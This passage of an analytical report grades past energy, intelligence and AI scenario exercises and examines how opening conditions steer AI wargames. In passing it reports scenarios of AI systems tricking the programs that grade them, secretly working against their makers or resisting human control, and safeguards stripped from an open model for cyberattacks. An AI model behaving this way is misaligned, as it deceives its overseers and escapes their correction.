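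- **Combination.** Did any single scenario contain the values that occurred together? In a good-and-bad pair, access might continue while open-weight models keep up, or end while they fall behind. If access ends and open-weight models keep up, both values are somewhere in the pair, but neither story describes the result.

Advisers can easily pass the range check by writing a wide set. If their scenarios put the price of a model anywhere from a tenth of today's to ten times as much, the real price will almost certainly fall inside, but ministers can't budget with a range that wide. The combination check is much harder to pass. If a set has a 90% chance of including the real value of each of six independent figures, it has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of including all six. Even if it does include them all, there may be no single scenario that comes close to the whole combination.

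A scenario set can also miss the future because people acted on its warnings. *What we got wrong*, by the European Union's security think tank, EUISS, cites the warning that computers would crash on 1 January 2000 as an example. The paper also judges one prediction too early. It lists as wishful thinking a 2005 prediction that an AI would win a Nobel Prize in the 2020s, although the decade has three years left.

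### British energy scenarios

*Energy scenario choices*, by Trutnevyte, McDowall and colleagues, reviewed 12 British scenario exercises from 1978 to 2002. Seven gave enough detail to compare their energy demand figures with actual demand. Together, they covered the overall trend. But the trade department's 1995 and 2000 projections missed it, although the department had expected the 1995 set to cover the likely range. That set had six scenarios, combining three rates of economic growth (1.75%, 2.25% and 2.75%) with two oil prices. It was a multi-axis set, but both axes were familiar quantities, and the department varied them only modestly.

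The exercises did worse at anticipating the factors that decided what happened. The government privatised the electricity and gas industries and opened them to competition in the 1980s and 1990s, and none of the exercises from that time considered this. All 12 assumed steady economic growth, so none included a downturn like the one in 2008.

The modellers of the 1970s and 1980s also expected too much coal and too little gas. They knew about gas-fired power stations, but most agreed that gas was too valuable to burn for electricity. The only scenario of the time in which gas became important came about almost by accident. In 1982 researchers at the University of Birmingham ran a scenario without nuclear power, and gas replaced it in their model. That scenario still fails the combination check, because Britain never gave up nuclear power.

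Some scenarios were right about emissions for the wrong reason. After 1997, most of the exercises assumed that climate policy would cut emissions. Emissions did fall, but Trutnevyte and colleagues attribute much of the fall to the economic crisis, the decline of heavy industry and a switch away from coal to reduce local air pollution. A minister who compared only the totals could have concluded that climate policy was working much better than it was.

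*Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) looked at more than 80 later scenarios, from 2002 to 2009. Britain's final energy demand fell from the equivalent of 147 million tonnes of oil in 2002 to 116 million in 2022. Only one of the scenarios with usable data came close to the 2022 figure. This was "Red", a normative scenario from the Tyndall Centre, the climate research centre where Gharde and colleagues work. The researchers estimated each scenario's value for 2022 by drawing a straight line from its starting point to 2050, which misrepresents any scenario in which demand falls early or late. Covid, slow growth and the move of factories abroad also account for part of the real fall.

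The Tyndall scenario "Red" gets total demand roughly right but not how people use energy. In the Tyndall scenarios, electricity supplied at least 55% of household energy by 2022, but the real figure was 24%. All the scenarios also had coal in the energy mix in 2050, whereas Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

Still, the Tyndall researchers considered such low demand because they worked backwards from an emissions target instead of extending past trends, which supports including a wanted future in a set. The International Energy Agency's record is evidence against this. According to The Honest Broker, the agency's outlook scenarios tracked rising world energy demand well, while demand in its normative scenarios levelled off from about 2020. Solar power then grew much faster than in the normative scenarios, and nuclear power grew more slowly. A wanted future can extend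 the range of a set, but it seems to be partly luck whether the range extends in the right direction.

In Britain the errors mostly ran in one direction. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Mander and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where ten experts discussed why. Scenario writers had been too hopeful about coal plants that capture their carbon dioxide, and not hopeful enough about renewable energy or using less energy. Uncertainty alone should have produced more mixed errors. Several participants blamed the government departments that commissioned the studies and set their terms. One modeller replied that it had been reasonable to expect carbon capture to succeed, since oil companies had used the equipment for years. That modeller was "absolutely certain" that the field is now making the same mistake with technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

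Ten people's recollections can't prove that the commissioning departments were responsible. But if a team's errors are mostly in the same direction, asking it for more scenarios won't help much. Trutnevyte and colleagues found the widest coverage when they combined the work of different organisations. The campaign group Friends of the Earth published scenarios that looked extreme at the time but came closer to actual demand than the government's 1979 forecast.

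### Shell and American intelligence

Most assessments of Shell's scenarios come from Shell itself, and they are lenient. *Signals & Signposts*, which Shell published after the financial crisis, said that "Scramble" and "Blueprints" remained "a credible vision of what may lie ahead". Shell's *Five years on from Covid-19* (2025) concludes that the issues of 2025 "aren't fundamentally different" from those its planners had identified in 2020. It is hard to think of an event that would have contradicted either statement. Shell's planners were more informative when they admitted that the protests in Seattle were hard to reconcile with their 1998 scenarios.

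The US National Intelligence Council, which publishes the *Global Trends* reports on the world 15 to 20 years ahead, asked academics to review the first four. According to the council's *Track Record of Global Trends Works*, the reviewers found that the reports got the direction of change right ("China up, Russia down") but tended to underestimate its speed. They also wanted more attention to crises. For example, the edition about 2015, published the year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, mentioned neither al-Qaeda nor the possibility of a terrorist attack on American soil (Washington Times, 2012).

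Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* (2020) judged six items in the 2004 report right, three partly right and four wrong. These counts don't give a success rate, because the journalist chose the 13 items afterwards and some came from the report's scenarios, which were not predictions. One scenario had "America Firster" groups trying to drive the United Nations out of New York, which the article judged right. Another had a new caliphate that attracted followers online, which it judged partly right. Elements of both scenarios had appeared by 2020, so someone who read only one of them would have been prepared for only some of what happened.

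The two reviews disagree about Russia. The academics counted its decline as a success for the reports, while Defense One counted Russia as a failure because the 2004 report had described Moscow reasserting control over former Soviet states as improbable. The academics were writing before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so the same scenarios can pass or fail depending on when they are reviewed.

Claims about such distant dates may not be worth grading as forecasts. In a passage quoted in The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012), Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock doubt that anyone can forecast much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead. AI scenarios usually look less than ten years ahead, but their field changes much faster.

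### The British AI scenarios after three years

The scenarios that the Government Office for Science prepared in 2023 describe 2030, so nobody can fully assess them yet. Their 2026 update records what had changed since then. In March 2024, the best AI systems could, about half the time, complete software tasks that take a person four minutes. By February 2026, they could do the same with 12-hour tasks. Task length had grown 180-fold in 23 months, doubling roughly every three months. The Chinese company DeepSeek had ended America's uncontested lead in January 2025, and American policy had shifted from safety towards growth.

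The Government Office for Science reviewed its five critical uncertainties and decided that they still covered the main questions, except that job losses needed to be separated from adoption. The set therefore passes the check on deciding factors, but the check was easy to pass because the office assessed its own work, and events could hardly have shown that headings as broad as "capability" and "geopolitics" were wrong. The office also rewrote all the evidence under those headings.

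The update has a narrower range in one respect. Even its lowest capability score assumes further progress, so the set no longer includes a future in which AI soon stops improving. Anyone assessing in 2030 how good the office's foresight was should grade the 2023 scenarios as well as the revised ones.

### The fate of the Plateau

The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios contain more dated claims. In the *Advanced AI* version (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the Plateau scenario begins with reasoning models that do well at coding and mathematics but "fumble basic physics questions" and might answer that bowling balls float. AI companies then run out of good training data and investors lose interest. By late 2026, progress has largely stalled.

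AI progress had not stalled by then. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined internal company data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into a single index, on which the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points.

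| Plateau's account of 2025 and 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Coding agents become routine in software teams | Correct, and AI now writes most of the leading companies' code |
| AI systems learn to trick the programs that grade them | Correct, but progress continued |
| A European company almost matches the leaders by the end of 2025 | The leaders in 2026 are American, followed by Chinese companies |
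| Money for huge new data centres dries up | Spending rose sharply |
| Talk of an AI arms race largely fades | Washington is still debating how to stay ahead of China |

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion that year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. AI shares then fell sharply in November, partly because investors doubted the returns. Funding could still run out, but that would happen later than in the scenario and after models had become much more capable.

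One part of Plateau arrived early. In its darker ending, a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model by December 2027. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for cheap automated attacks that overwhelm small companies and local governments. The agents' insights are often shallow but very numerous. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had warned of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of them using cheap open models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. Plateau described them well but placed them in a world where AI had nearly stalled before a late breakthrough.

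Plateau is only one of five scenarios, so its failure doesn't mean that the set failed. "Big AI", in which capable agents still need human oversight and a few American companies dominate, looks more like 2026. But it assumes that China cannot match American AI, and the gap is now a matter of months. The set also separates futures by whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. If METR's doubling is a fair measure of that speedup, October 2026 falls below the threshold, in the same category as a world where AI doesn't speed up research at all. A yes-or-no axis can therefore hide a large change that falls short of its threshold.

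### AI 2027 after twenty months

AI 2027 is easier to grade because it gives so many dates and numbers. In February 2026, its authors graded the part of the story set in 2025. They found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the story's pace, while most of the descriptive claims were on schedule. At 65% of the pace, the 29 months from publication to Agent-4 would become about 45, and Agent-4 would arrive around the end of 2028 instead of in September 2027.

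The METR assessment suggests that the pace has since picked up. In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in early 2027, so a steady rise would give about 2.5 in October 2026. METR's factor of two is for the overall improvement of models, which also depends on computing power. If algorithms used to provide half of that improvement and the other half continued at its old rate, algorithms would have to advance three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). The algorithmic speedup would be lower if Anthropic also benefited from extra computing power. The story therefore looks roughly on schedule for one company in algorithmic progress, which drives its plot.

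It doesn't fit every company, though. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in late November one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building successor models a major factor in recent gains. AI 2027 has a single American leader, OpenBrain, but in November 2026 Epoch AI found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models roughly tied, and Google had briefly led another index a few weeks before. The Chinese company in the story is about six months behind in mid-2026, about twice the gap that Asia Society reported.

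The most consequential predictions cannot be checked yet. In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in early 2027, and the committee votes that October. Accurate predictions about coding agents in 2025 and 2026 give little reason to trust the prediction that an AI system will secretly work against its makers in 2027, because the two require quite different evidence.

### Errors of speed and errors of structure

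A simple way to sort these failures is to move the dates in a scenario and see whether it then fits what happened. AI 2027's account of 2025 mostly does, so its main error there was placing events too early. The *Global Trends* reports made the opposite error about China, whose power grew faster than they projected. Other errors are structural, and changing the dates would not fix them. AI 2027 has no second leading company, for example, and the British energy scenarios of the 1980s did not include privatisation.

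Plateau's error is mainly one of structure. It attributes the slowdown mostly to a shortage of data and to AI systems that cheat their graders, but developers have made rapid progress despite the cheating. AI progress may still slow down in 2028, but if the cause is a shortage of electricity or money, Plateau will have been wrong about the cause as well as the date, and governments will need a different response.

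Errors about speed are easier to correct on paper, but they can do just as much harm. The mid-sized country needs 40 months to train its hospitals to work without AI. Ministers who had read Plateau's darker ending and prepared for a wave of attacks around the start of 2028 would have anticipated the attacks but still been more than a year late.

A scenario with the wrong structure can hide an option. Ministers who pictured a single leading company, as in AI 2027, would treat the hospital contract as a choice between that company's models and something clearly worse. If several American companies had similarly capable models, the ministers could ask for the right to switch suppliers. That would protect the hospitals if one supplier went bankrupt, but not if the US government cut off access to all the suppliers at once.

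## Do companies and governments that use scenarios decide better?

Anticipating the future only helps if someone then acts differently. A government can have a scenario in which its AI supplier goes bankrupt and still sign a contract with no right to switch. People who believe that scenarios change decisions usually point to Shell in 1973. In the popular version of the story, which the training website Mind Tools retells, Shell's planners saw the oil shock coming, the company acted well before its competitors, and within a year it rose from the seventh most profitable oil company to the second.

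### What Shell's planners expected

In October 1973 oil-exporting countries cut production and raised prices, and oil soon cost about four times as much. Shell's planners had been warning of something similar for more than a year. In September 1972 they showed top managers six scenarios, including three in which supplies ran short around 1975, when the exporters were due to renegotiate prices with the oil companies.

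In the other three, the world avoided a shortage. Wack explains that Shell included these to show managers how much they were taking for granted. The "three miracles" scenario required explorers to find enough oil in every region at once, exporters to pump as much as their customers wanted, and, because there would be no spare capacity, no war or accident to interrupt supplies. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough oil. If four regions had to succeed and their chances were independent, the chance of all four succeeding would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

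The planners did less well on the oil price. Jefferson (2022) reports in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* that a Shell study of January 1971 did not consider prices above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, and that the highest price in the scenario book of January 1973 was $6.15. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, recalls telling its chairman to expect $10 to $12, and says the actual increase was in line with this. By his account, the highest price in the scenarios was little more than half the actual price. The shock also hurt growth and raised inflation more than Shell's operating companies had expected.

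Accounts differ even on when Shell's planners came up with their most famous image, "the rapids". Wack, writing in 1985, compares Shell in 1973 to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend, and uses the term for that year's scenarios. Jefferson says a colleague came up with it for a report issued in October 1974, a year after the oil shock. The planners certainly gave the warning itself earlier, in May 1973, when they issued a 38-page report with a single scenario of an oil crisis and urged governments to prepare for it.

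### What Shell's managers did

Wack estimated that some months after Shell's 1972 scenarios were presented, no more than a third of its important decision centres were acting on them. His team decided that it had to change how managers saw the world, and rebuilt the scenarios around a disruption that it now treated as certain. Wack considered the 1973 set far more effective, but he also wrote that the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts. This is the nearest thing in Shell's record to a comparison of two scenario structures, but it is weak evidence about the effect of structure because a real oil crisis came so soon after the second set.

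The clearest example of scenarios leading to a large investment is Shell's move into nuclear power, which ended badly. One of the four scenarios of 1971 had coal and nuclear power supplying a much larger share of the world's energy. Jimmy Davidson, then Shell's head of planning, later said that the planners' work had led directly to the company's investments in both. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had developed a new kind of reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner bought it out in 1981. A good decision can have a bad result, but Jefferson reports that some people had seen clear warnings in 1971 about how long nuclear plants take to build. The purchase looks more like a bet on one scenario than a robust option.

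Other decisions turned out better. In 1975 Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because its markets seemed to be recovering. Jefferson says the medium-term scenarios helped persuade its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. Economics Online's *The 1973 Oil Crisis and Shell's Scenario Planning* credits the scenarios with a policy of upgrading refineries to turn heavy fuels into lighter ones, which customers found harder to replace. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its excess oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling because of the Iran-Iraq War.

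These examples all come from participants or admirers, and none shows what the same managers would have done without scenarios. Shell's profits don't settle the question either. In *Ghost in a Shell*, the historian Andersson (2021) notes that oil companies in general made spectacular profits from the price increase. A company's rank among them would also have depended on where it got its oil and which products it sold.

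Shell was not the only company to foresee trouble. Andersson describes a 1967 study in which BP foresaw exporters restricting supplies. Even Wilkinson and Kupers, both former Shell insiders, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than its competitors. They believe that Shell's narrower scenarios, such as those about a single project or country, did lead to better decisions, but that its global scenarios helped "only indirectly".

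Historians disagree about how much the scenarios influenced Shell. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its legitimacy from a growing "thought leadership industry", in which companies relied on the charisma of the people presenting scenarios. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, reports that Fosbrook also questions whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations. Turnbull disagrees, citing Wack's own papers as evidence that they did influence the company. One effect Turnbull documents is Shell's decision to warn governments, which followed a retreat at a French monastery where Wack and a colleague frustrated senior executives for four or five days to make them more receptive.

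Wilkinson and Kupers write that Shell's managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s, and that the company came close to ending the programme at least three times. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) say that support from senior managers was not enough for the method to become established. Shell also had to train people, coordinate their work and redesign its whole planning system. If that is right, a government that copies Shell's scenarios would also need to make these organisational changes, which are harder than producing the scenarios.

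A later case suggests that scenarios might help even when they don't predict what happens. Vecchiato found that Shell's managers in Russia noticed and reacted to changes in the energy market faster than other foreign companies did, although the scenarios had not predicted those changes. Vecchiato thinks the scenarios had changed the managers' beliefs about what gave a company an advantage there. But this is one company in one country, and its managers may have been quicker for other reasons.

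### Do companies that use scenarios earn more?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing many companies. In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting. According to the European Environment Agency, companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. By 2009, the agency's reviewers had found no other study of how using scenarios affects organisations' performance.

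Phadnis and colleagues point out that the study can't rule out the opposite explanation, that stronger companies are more likely to use scenarios. A profitable company can afford a planning department, while a struggling one may close it. Good management could also cause both the planning and the profits. Suppose an industry has 50 well-run companies that earn a 12% return and 50 badly run ones that earn 6%. If the well-run companies are more likely to use scenarios, companies that use them will earn more on average even if scenarios have no effect.

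| | Well-run companies (12% return) | Badly run companies (6% return) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use scenarios | 40 | 10 | 10.8% |
| Don't use scenarios | 10 | 40 | 7.2% |

In an invented example, companies that use scenarios earn 3.6 percentage points more only because they are better run, so a badly run company that started using scenarios would gain nothing. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to compare companies that were equally well run beforehand, or persuade some companies chosen at random to adopt the method.

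Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, who concluded that formal foresight work helps companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. These are plausible ways for scenarios to improve decisions, but a survey mostly collects the impressions of people who may have chosen or run the work. Like Phelps and colleagues, Rohrbeck and Schwarz examined the value of using such methods at all, so neither study would help a minister choose between a pair of scenarios and a grid.

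### A shift towards intuition

Other researchers have looked at how people make decisions instead of how much their companies earn. *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (Bodin, Chermack and Coons, 2016) surveyed 170 people before and after scenario workshops, and another 44 who filled in the same questionnaire twice without attending a workshop. The paper describes ten organisations, all in the United States, although its subtitle mentions four companies. In the workshops, participants made a two-by-two grid of scenarios and plotted the risk and return of their organisation's main decisions in each one.

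The questionnaire measures five decision-making styles, each on a scale from 1 to 5. "Dependent" means relying on other people's advice, and "spontaneous" means deciding as quickly as possible.

| Style | Workshop group, before | Workshop group, after | Comparison group, before | Comparison group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
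| Dependent | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

Bodin and colleagues welcome the shift from rational to intuitive decisions. They think people who have worked through several futures get better at piecing together what they see around them. They also expected people who had planned together to value each other's advice more. Both ideas are reasonable, and few would object to people putting off fewer decisions.

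The fall in the rational score is harder to welcome. People score highly on that style if they say they double-check their sources and decide logically and systematically. A minister about to sign a ten-year contract for hospital AI would probably want advisers to do more of that after a workshop. One item on the intuitive scale measures whether people think it matters more that a decision feels right than that there is a rational reason for it.

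The change may also reflect the workshop more than how participants later made decisions. They answered the second questionnaire at the end of the scenario sessions, and most of the questions concern what they generally do, which can hardly have changed by then. They may have described themselves in terms the workshop encouraged. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and the workshop group already scored 0.81 points higher on the rational style before the sessions. Every organisation used the same kind of grid, so the study only compares taking part with not taking part. A pair of scenarios or a single story might have had the same effect.

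### How scenarios reach governments

Companies usually judge their decisions partly by profit, but governments have many aims, and their scenarios often affect policy by changing what officials talk about. Shell's scenarios are an early example. In October 1973 Wack and other planners visited the governments of oil-importing countries to persuade them that a crisis was likely. Turnbull argues from British archives that scenarios influenced how Edward Heath's government responded to the energy crisis. Current and former oil company employees working in government helped introduce the method there, along with the ideas that Britain should save energy and that competition was the best way to do so.

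Shell had its own reason to want importing countries to use less oil, because its planners thought lower demand would weaken the exporters' position and make them less likely to nationalise the industry. Andersson suggests the scenarios were "tools of influence", which Shell used to present itself as a guardian of the world's common interest in oil. The advice to save energy may have been good for Britain anyway. But a scenario can change a government's policy without improving it, and officials who read Anthropic's pair of futures have the same reason to ask what Anthropic stands to gain.

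For evidence on governments' own scenarios, the European Environment Agency had RAND researchers review 52 pieces of work that evaluated scenarios or methods for using them. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim, although the limited research on effects was mostly favourable. Their examples from public policy suggest that the effects are usually indirect:

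- In four exercises on global environmental change, people mainly used the climate scenarios as material for further modelling and analysis, and sometimes to frame public debate.
- Practitioners and policymakers who reviewed foresight work together concluded that it had limited relevance to practical decisions.
- Managers and other participants in workshops for a Californian water agency came to understand the risks of climate change better, and changed their views on how to respond.

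The Californian workshops came closest to affecting a decision, perhaps because a single agency was responsible for responding. The reviewers note that scenario writers in government often struggle to identify a single client. In the mid-sized country, the health ministry would run the hospitals' AI, the foreign ministry would negotiate access to American models, and the finance ministry would pay for any backup. A scenario could convince all three that losing access was a serious risk and still not lead any of them to buy backup computers.

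Another study in the review found that managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they can do nothing about. Ministers of a mid-sized country could easily react this way to "Take-Off", in which an AI system secretly resists human control. They might take it more seriously if their advisers also showed them what the country could do, such as making sure hospitals can still work without AI.

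The review's one comparison of methods concerns what the scenarios included, not the decisions that followed. Among 22 scenario studies, all but one of the exercises that included a surprise used an intuitive process instead of a formal one. None of the exercises based on models included any. Other researchers in the review argued that crossing two axes tends to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent. A government that fears it has overlooked something may therefore do better starting with a loose discussion than with a grid.

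### The US Coast Guard

Few public bodies have used scenarios for as long as the US Coast Guard. It began in 1998 with an exercise called Long View, which became Project Evergreen, and now repeats the process about every four years. Peter Scoblic studied the programme when it was 23 years old to learn how such a programme takes root, lasts and influences strategy. His paper, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, recommends foresight work throughout the US government.

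Participants in the U.S. Coast Guard's Evergreen programme work with scenarios set about 25 years ahead, far enough to unsettle their usual beliefs, and look for strategies that the service can start on immediately. According to Defense Media Network's *Project Evergreen*, the round that ended in 2009 produced 13 core strategies that then informed the service's other plans. The Coast Guard itself says that Evergreen established "maritime domain awareness", roughly knowing what is going on at sea, as a central idea in its strategy, and that it has used the programme's insights for short-, medium- and long-term decisions. The Business of Government credits Evergreen with identifying cybersecurity as a strategic priority.

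In 2020, a RAND research centre found that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning "generally lack obvious connections" to any systematic foresight work, as quoted by CNAS (2022), an American security think tank. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that Evergreen guides decisions, but both accounts could be partly true. Scenarios might bring cybersecurity to an admiral's attention even if the officials who write the budget never have to consult them.

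Cybersecurity is also weak evidence, because many organisations came to see it as a priority without 25-year scenarios. Evergreen's newer subjects may offer a better test. *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond* (Shapiro, 2025) lists Evergreen's latest reports, on space, Antarctica, the seabed and hostile acts short of war. If the Coast Guard starts funding seabed work several years before similar services do, and its budget papers cite the scenarios, the case for Evergreen will be stronger.

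That would still be evidence for the whole programme, with its workshops, wargames and repeated cycles. The Coast Guard has not run a similar programme with only two scenarios, or one built around a future it wants, so its experience can't show whether the scenarios' structure matters.

### Britain's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its 2023 AI scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. The health department, for example, adapted them to its own needs. This shows that officials found the scenarios worth using, but not whether any department changed a policy after testing it.

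Sometimes changing nothing is the right decision. To tell whether the scenarios helped, a department would have to record what it planned before the test, what it changed, and why. For the hospital contract, the record might show that officials had planned to sign for ten years, found that hospitals could not cope if access ended, and added money for backup computers. If an official reports only that the department "considered the AI scenarios", no one can check whether they made a difference.

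The Government Office for Science wants the updated scenarios to be a shared baseline for planning across government. Wack saw a similar benefit at Shell, where managers from Finland to New Zealand could use the same terms for the same futures while making their own decisions. Departments that share a baseline can also notice when their plans conflict, for example if the health and defence ministries both count on the same backup computers in an emergency.

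The drawback is that every department inherits the same omissions. The British set has no scenario in which very capable AI spreads slowly. If that happens, the health ministry may have bought systems that hospitals aren't ready to use, and the employment ministry may have paid for retraining schemes that few people need yet. Departments that had written their own scenarios would have made different mistakes, and one might have warned the others.

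## How the starting scenario steers AI wargames and tabletop exercises

Exercises let a department test a policy against players who react to it, whereas nobody in a written scenario does. In a tabletop exercise, players take roles, such as president or health minister, and discuss how to respond as a scenario unfolds. In a wargame, opposing teams make moves that change each other's situation. Many organisers use the two terms interchangeably. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND alone has run "hundreds" of these games about advanced AI.

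The starting scenario and rules of an AI wargame or tabletop exercise, written before the players arrive, can make a race or a deal more likely. Yet journalists and think tanks often treat the results as evidence of how a real AI crisis would go.

### How organisers can tilt a game

Suppose the mid-sized country's foreign ministry runs an exercise to find out whether the United States and China would race or make a deal. In the scenario, an American company has built an AI system that can do most of its own research. A separate team plays each government. The organisers have to make five choices, each of which could bias the result.

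| Part of the exercise | A version that favours racing | A version that favours a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Opening situation | China has just stolen the company's previous model | The two governments began talks on AI safety last month |
| Roles | Each team consists of generals and spies | Each team also has a diplomat and a safety researcher |
| Events during play | A spy reports a secret Chinese data centre | AI systems escape control for a day in both countries |
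| Allowed moves | Ban chip exports, sabotage a laboratory, spend more | The same moves, plus an offer of mutual inspections |
| Rules for judging | The team with the best AI wins | Both teams lose if either builds an unsafe system |

Even a neutral-looking rule, such as the odds that a deal holds, can decide the outcome. Suppose a team scores 4 for racing, 7 for a deal that holds and 1 for a deal the other side breaks. If the moderator gives deals a 40% chance of holding, signing has an expected score of 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.4, so a sensible team races. At 60% the expected score is 4.6, and a sensible team signs. A ministry running this exercise would mainly learn how likely its moderator thinks treaties are to hold.

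Moderators make similar rulings in real games. *Beyond human control* (2025) describes a session in Paris in which 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, a game about competition in AI. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories. That ruling is defensible, but another moderator might have decided that the ban made China more willing to negotiate. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* who had played in another AI wargame wished that the results of creative strategies depended less on a moderator's hurried decisions.

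Contrary Research, part of an American venture capital firm, designed a game that more obviously encourages competition. The game was made for a retreat and takes its opening from AI 2027. Each team has four private scores, which an AI system updates after every round, and the team with the highest combined score wins. The instructions warn players that "cooperation creates vulnerability". The sample moves include poaching researchers from OpenBrain, leaking its safety concerns to a newspaper and giving away a model to undercut its revenue. If teams compete fiercely under these conditions, that is little evidence of how AI companies would behave.

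### A game that could not end in a deal

*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 with members of two US House committees. The politicians played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government.

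The game opened in the summer of 2027, with China effectively quarantining Taiwan and preparing to attack American transport networks. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defences, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and then also attacked the software the Americans had left exposed.

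The rules explain part of this result. In an invented example, each side has 20 tokens, and the attacker needs three more than the defender to win a target. If the defender puts two tokens on every target, the attacker can win four targets by putting five on each. If winning took six extra tokens, the attacker could win only two. The agent also chose its attacks after seeing the American defences. In the rules that CSIS describes, neither side could spend a token on a truce, so the game could show members of Congress where their defences were thin, but not whether the two governments would have found a way out of the crisis.

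CSIS concluded that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but showing that would require comparing the agent's moves with those of people who know how Chinese leaders decide. An agent trained largely on past hacking may also choose hacking too often. CSIS recommends that longer exercises vary the warning time, the order of attacks and how far private companies cooperate.

### RAND's Day After exercises

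RAND's series covers a wider range of crises. Girven, one of its organisers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. In the usual format, 10 to 16 players spend two hours advising the American president on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. They discuss options that their fictional staffs have prepared. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn.

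RAND publishes the results one scenario at a time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", which opens with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then an American company announces that it has AGI and asks for government support.

Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold China back, while those who worried more about the dangers of AI itself were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Opening with a Chinese decision to race therefore did not make everyone want to race. But every group had this opening, so the six runs can't show how many players would have favoured an understanding if Beijing had proposed one first.

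Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another report titled *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of "Robot Insurgency". In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who was responsible. The players' advice depended on whom they blamed:

- **China:** The attack was an act of war, and the United States should move quickly to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan.
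- **Terrorists:** The United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China.
- **An AI system that nobody controls:** The United States should work with China immediately to lock down networks.

The players thought that the government could not mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time. Changing only the named attacker in the opening, from China to a rogue AI, would therefore probably shift players from confrontation to cooperation. This is the clearest sign from the AI exercises that one detail can reverse the advice, but the evidence is indirect because the players discussed what they would do in each case instead of playing through each one.

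In the second turn, a week later, the players find out that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. Players who had wanted to mobilise against China now need its help, so they learn not to assign blame too early. If the second turn had confirmed that China was responsible, they would have learned from the same first turn not to hesitate.

Exercises on cyberattacks that did not concern AI support the finding about blame. A report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) compares games with several different openings. Players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less certain that a government was behind an attack. The openings also differed in other ways, which may also have affected the responses.

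Players' requests also depend on the crisis. For a third report, *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 people in which an AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The players in "Robot Insurgency" wanted to be able to shut down dangerous machines and run infrastructure on backup systems. A government that held only one of these exercises could easily mistake the needs of that crisis for its most urgent needs overall.

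### Exercises for other governments

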